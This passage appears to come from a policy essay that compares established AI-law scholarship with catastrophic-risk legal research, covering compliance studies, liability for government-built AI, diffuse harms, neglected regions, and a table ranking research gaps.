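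A company can satisfy a fairness rule without helping anyone. Suppose Meta could show an advertisement to equal numbers of men and women, but shows it to 600 men and 400 women. It could close the gap by showing the advertisement to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men, but in the second case the same number of women would see it as before. A researcher who measured only the gap would count both changes as successes.

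The best evidence about a law specific to AI comes from New York City's law on hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to publish the results of a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide that it doesn't cover them, so an outsider can't tell whether most of these employers were breaking the law or were exempt from it, which is a serious fault in a transparency law.

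Nobody has done comparable work on the frontier laws, mainly because they are new. Even a careful study of SB 53 would be difficult, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the law existed, so the frameworks they publish now aren't evidence that it worked. Studying developers that had no framework before the law would reveal more. Incident reports could also help, although companies file them confidentially. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of them.

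Colorado, whose rules on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027, offers a better experiment. To measure the rules' effect, researchers need to record, before that date, how employers explain rejections in Colorado and in a state without such rules. As of early December 2026, they had less than four weeks left to do this.

### Who could sue a government laboratory?

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that most proposals assume private companies will keep developing frontier AI, but that could change. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission.

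Established scholars have written much about AI that governments buy and use. For example, Gwen Shaffer's 2026 paper is about how cities could protect privacy through their contracts with suppliers. Neither conference had a paper on a government that trains its own frontier model. LawAI published a commentary on the Genesis Mission order in December 2025 and "AI Nationalization" in August 2026. The subject still counts as a gap because the test allows up to two titles, but LawAI may soon close it.

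Many of the legal tools both sides rely on would not work against a federal laboratory. A state law such as SB 53 couldn't bind it without permission from Congress, because the Constitution protects federal operations from state regulation. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for negligence but forbids punitive damages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that it also excludes strict liability for dangerous activities. Weil's proposal depends on both punitive damages and strict liability.

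Even negligence claims can fail after a disaster. In 1947, fertilizer made under a federal program exploded on ships at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims couldn't recover under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because the Act protects decisions that involve policy judgment, and planning the fertilizer program had involved many such decisions. Congress later compensated victims through a special law. If a federal AI project caused a catastrophe, the developer's main defense could be that it had made a policy choice.

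### Small harms and other countries

The established field does study harms that reach many people but hurt each of them only slightly, with at least four papers on them at the two conferences. Yafit Lev-Aretz objects that platforms treat one click as enough to justify surveillance of millions of people, yet courts won't let those people sue together. Yunsieg Kim argues that companies increasingly design consumer harm to be invisible, while the law depends on victims to notice it. Andrew Miller wants to help people who have been profiled find each other, and Steven Bellovin and Shreya Kochar try to measure harms that courts dismiss as too vague.

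Mainstream scholars have good reason to be interested in small harms to large numbers of people. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute that began with $30.22 in sales tax, the Supreme Court let companies use arbitration clauses to block customers' class actions. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to any business. None of LawAI's titles addresses this problem. A group concerned with catastrophe can reasonably leave it alone, at least until AI agents start causing harm of this kind.

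Both sides have studied China but largely neglected Africa, South Asia and Latin America. At least five of the 154 conference papers deal with China, including Liang Chen's study of how officials there loosened rules on sending data abroad without amending the main laws. In September 2026 LawAI published an article on frontier AI governance in China, and in October it published a commentary on making an AI deal with the country. None of the conference summaries names a country in the three neglected regions. Abungu's 2022 article and the fellowship in Nairobi are the clearest exceptions on either side.

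An American conference and an institute based in Washington and Cambridge will naturally miss work that scholars publish elsewhere, such as Indian lawyers' long-running arguments about the national identity system Aadhaar. The omission still matters to American and European readers, because South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, combines the two approaches that divide the scholars compared here. It sets duties for software used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and separate safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. No conference summary mentions the law, and neither does any LawAI title sampled for 2026.

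### Which of these gaps matter?

A gap matters if courts or legislators will soon need an answer and nobody else is well placed to provide it. It also matters if the scholars who haven't studied a subject know something that those studying it need. Otherwise it is a reasonable division of labor. The assessments below of which gaps matter are judgments, unlike the counts.

| Subject | Who has largely left it unstudied | Titles in the samples | Best counterexample | Verdict |
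|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and chip controls | Established field | 0 of 154 | Narechania and Sitaraman on market power | Division of labor |
| Theft of model weights | Established field | 0 of 154 | Solove and Hartzog on data breaches | Matters: data security law is relevant |
| AI used only inside its developer | Established field | 0 of 154 | Waldman's research inside companies | Matters: inspections raise Fourth Amendment questions |
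| Emergency powers over a dangerous model | Established field | 0 of 154 | The lawsuit over mobile network shutdowns | Matters: users would need a way to object |
| Loss of human control | Established field | 0 of 154 | Scherer's certification agency | Mostly division of labor |
| Discrimination | Catastrophic-risk research | 0 of 75 | Abungu on developing countries | Mostly division of labor |
| Policing and sentencing | Catastrophic-risk research | 1 of 75 | Winter on AI judges | Division of labor |
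| Welfare benefits | Catastrophic-risk research | 0 of 75 | The research agenda on executive-branch AI | Matters: AI agents may run these systems |
| Workers' data | Catastrophic-risk research | 0 of 75 | Work on AI whistleblowers | Division of labor |
| Children's safety | Catastrophic-risk research | 0 of 75 | Lior on a duty to protect users | Division of labor |
| Data protection | Catastrophic-risk research | 2 of 75 | De Mello Barreto on monitoring | Matters: misuse monitoring depends on it |
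| Whether AI laws change company behavior | Both | 2 of 154, none found at LawAI | Wright and colleagues on New York City | Matters most |
| Widespread but individually small harms | Catastrophic-risk research only | At least 4 of 154, none found at LawAI | None found at LawAI | Division of labor |
| AI that governments build | Both | 0 of 154, 2 of 75 | "AI Nationalization" | Matters: existing remedies may fail |
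| Countries outside the US, Europe and China | Both | None found in either sample | Abungu on developing countries | Matters: other laws are already in force |

The effect of AI laws should be studied first because every other proposal depends on it. If published audits don't change how employers hire, published safety frameworks could also fail to change how AI developers act, so both sides have reason to study this before an accident happens.

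Discrimination is the hardest entry to judge. So many scholars already study it that LawAI would add little by joining them, but anyone negotiating over federal preemption needs to know what the state rules on hiring software do to evaluate a deal. LawAI could probably learn enough from a conversation with a civil rights lawyer, without a research team.
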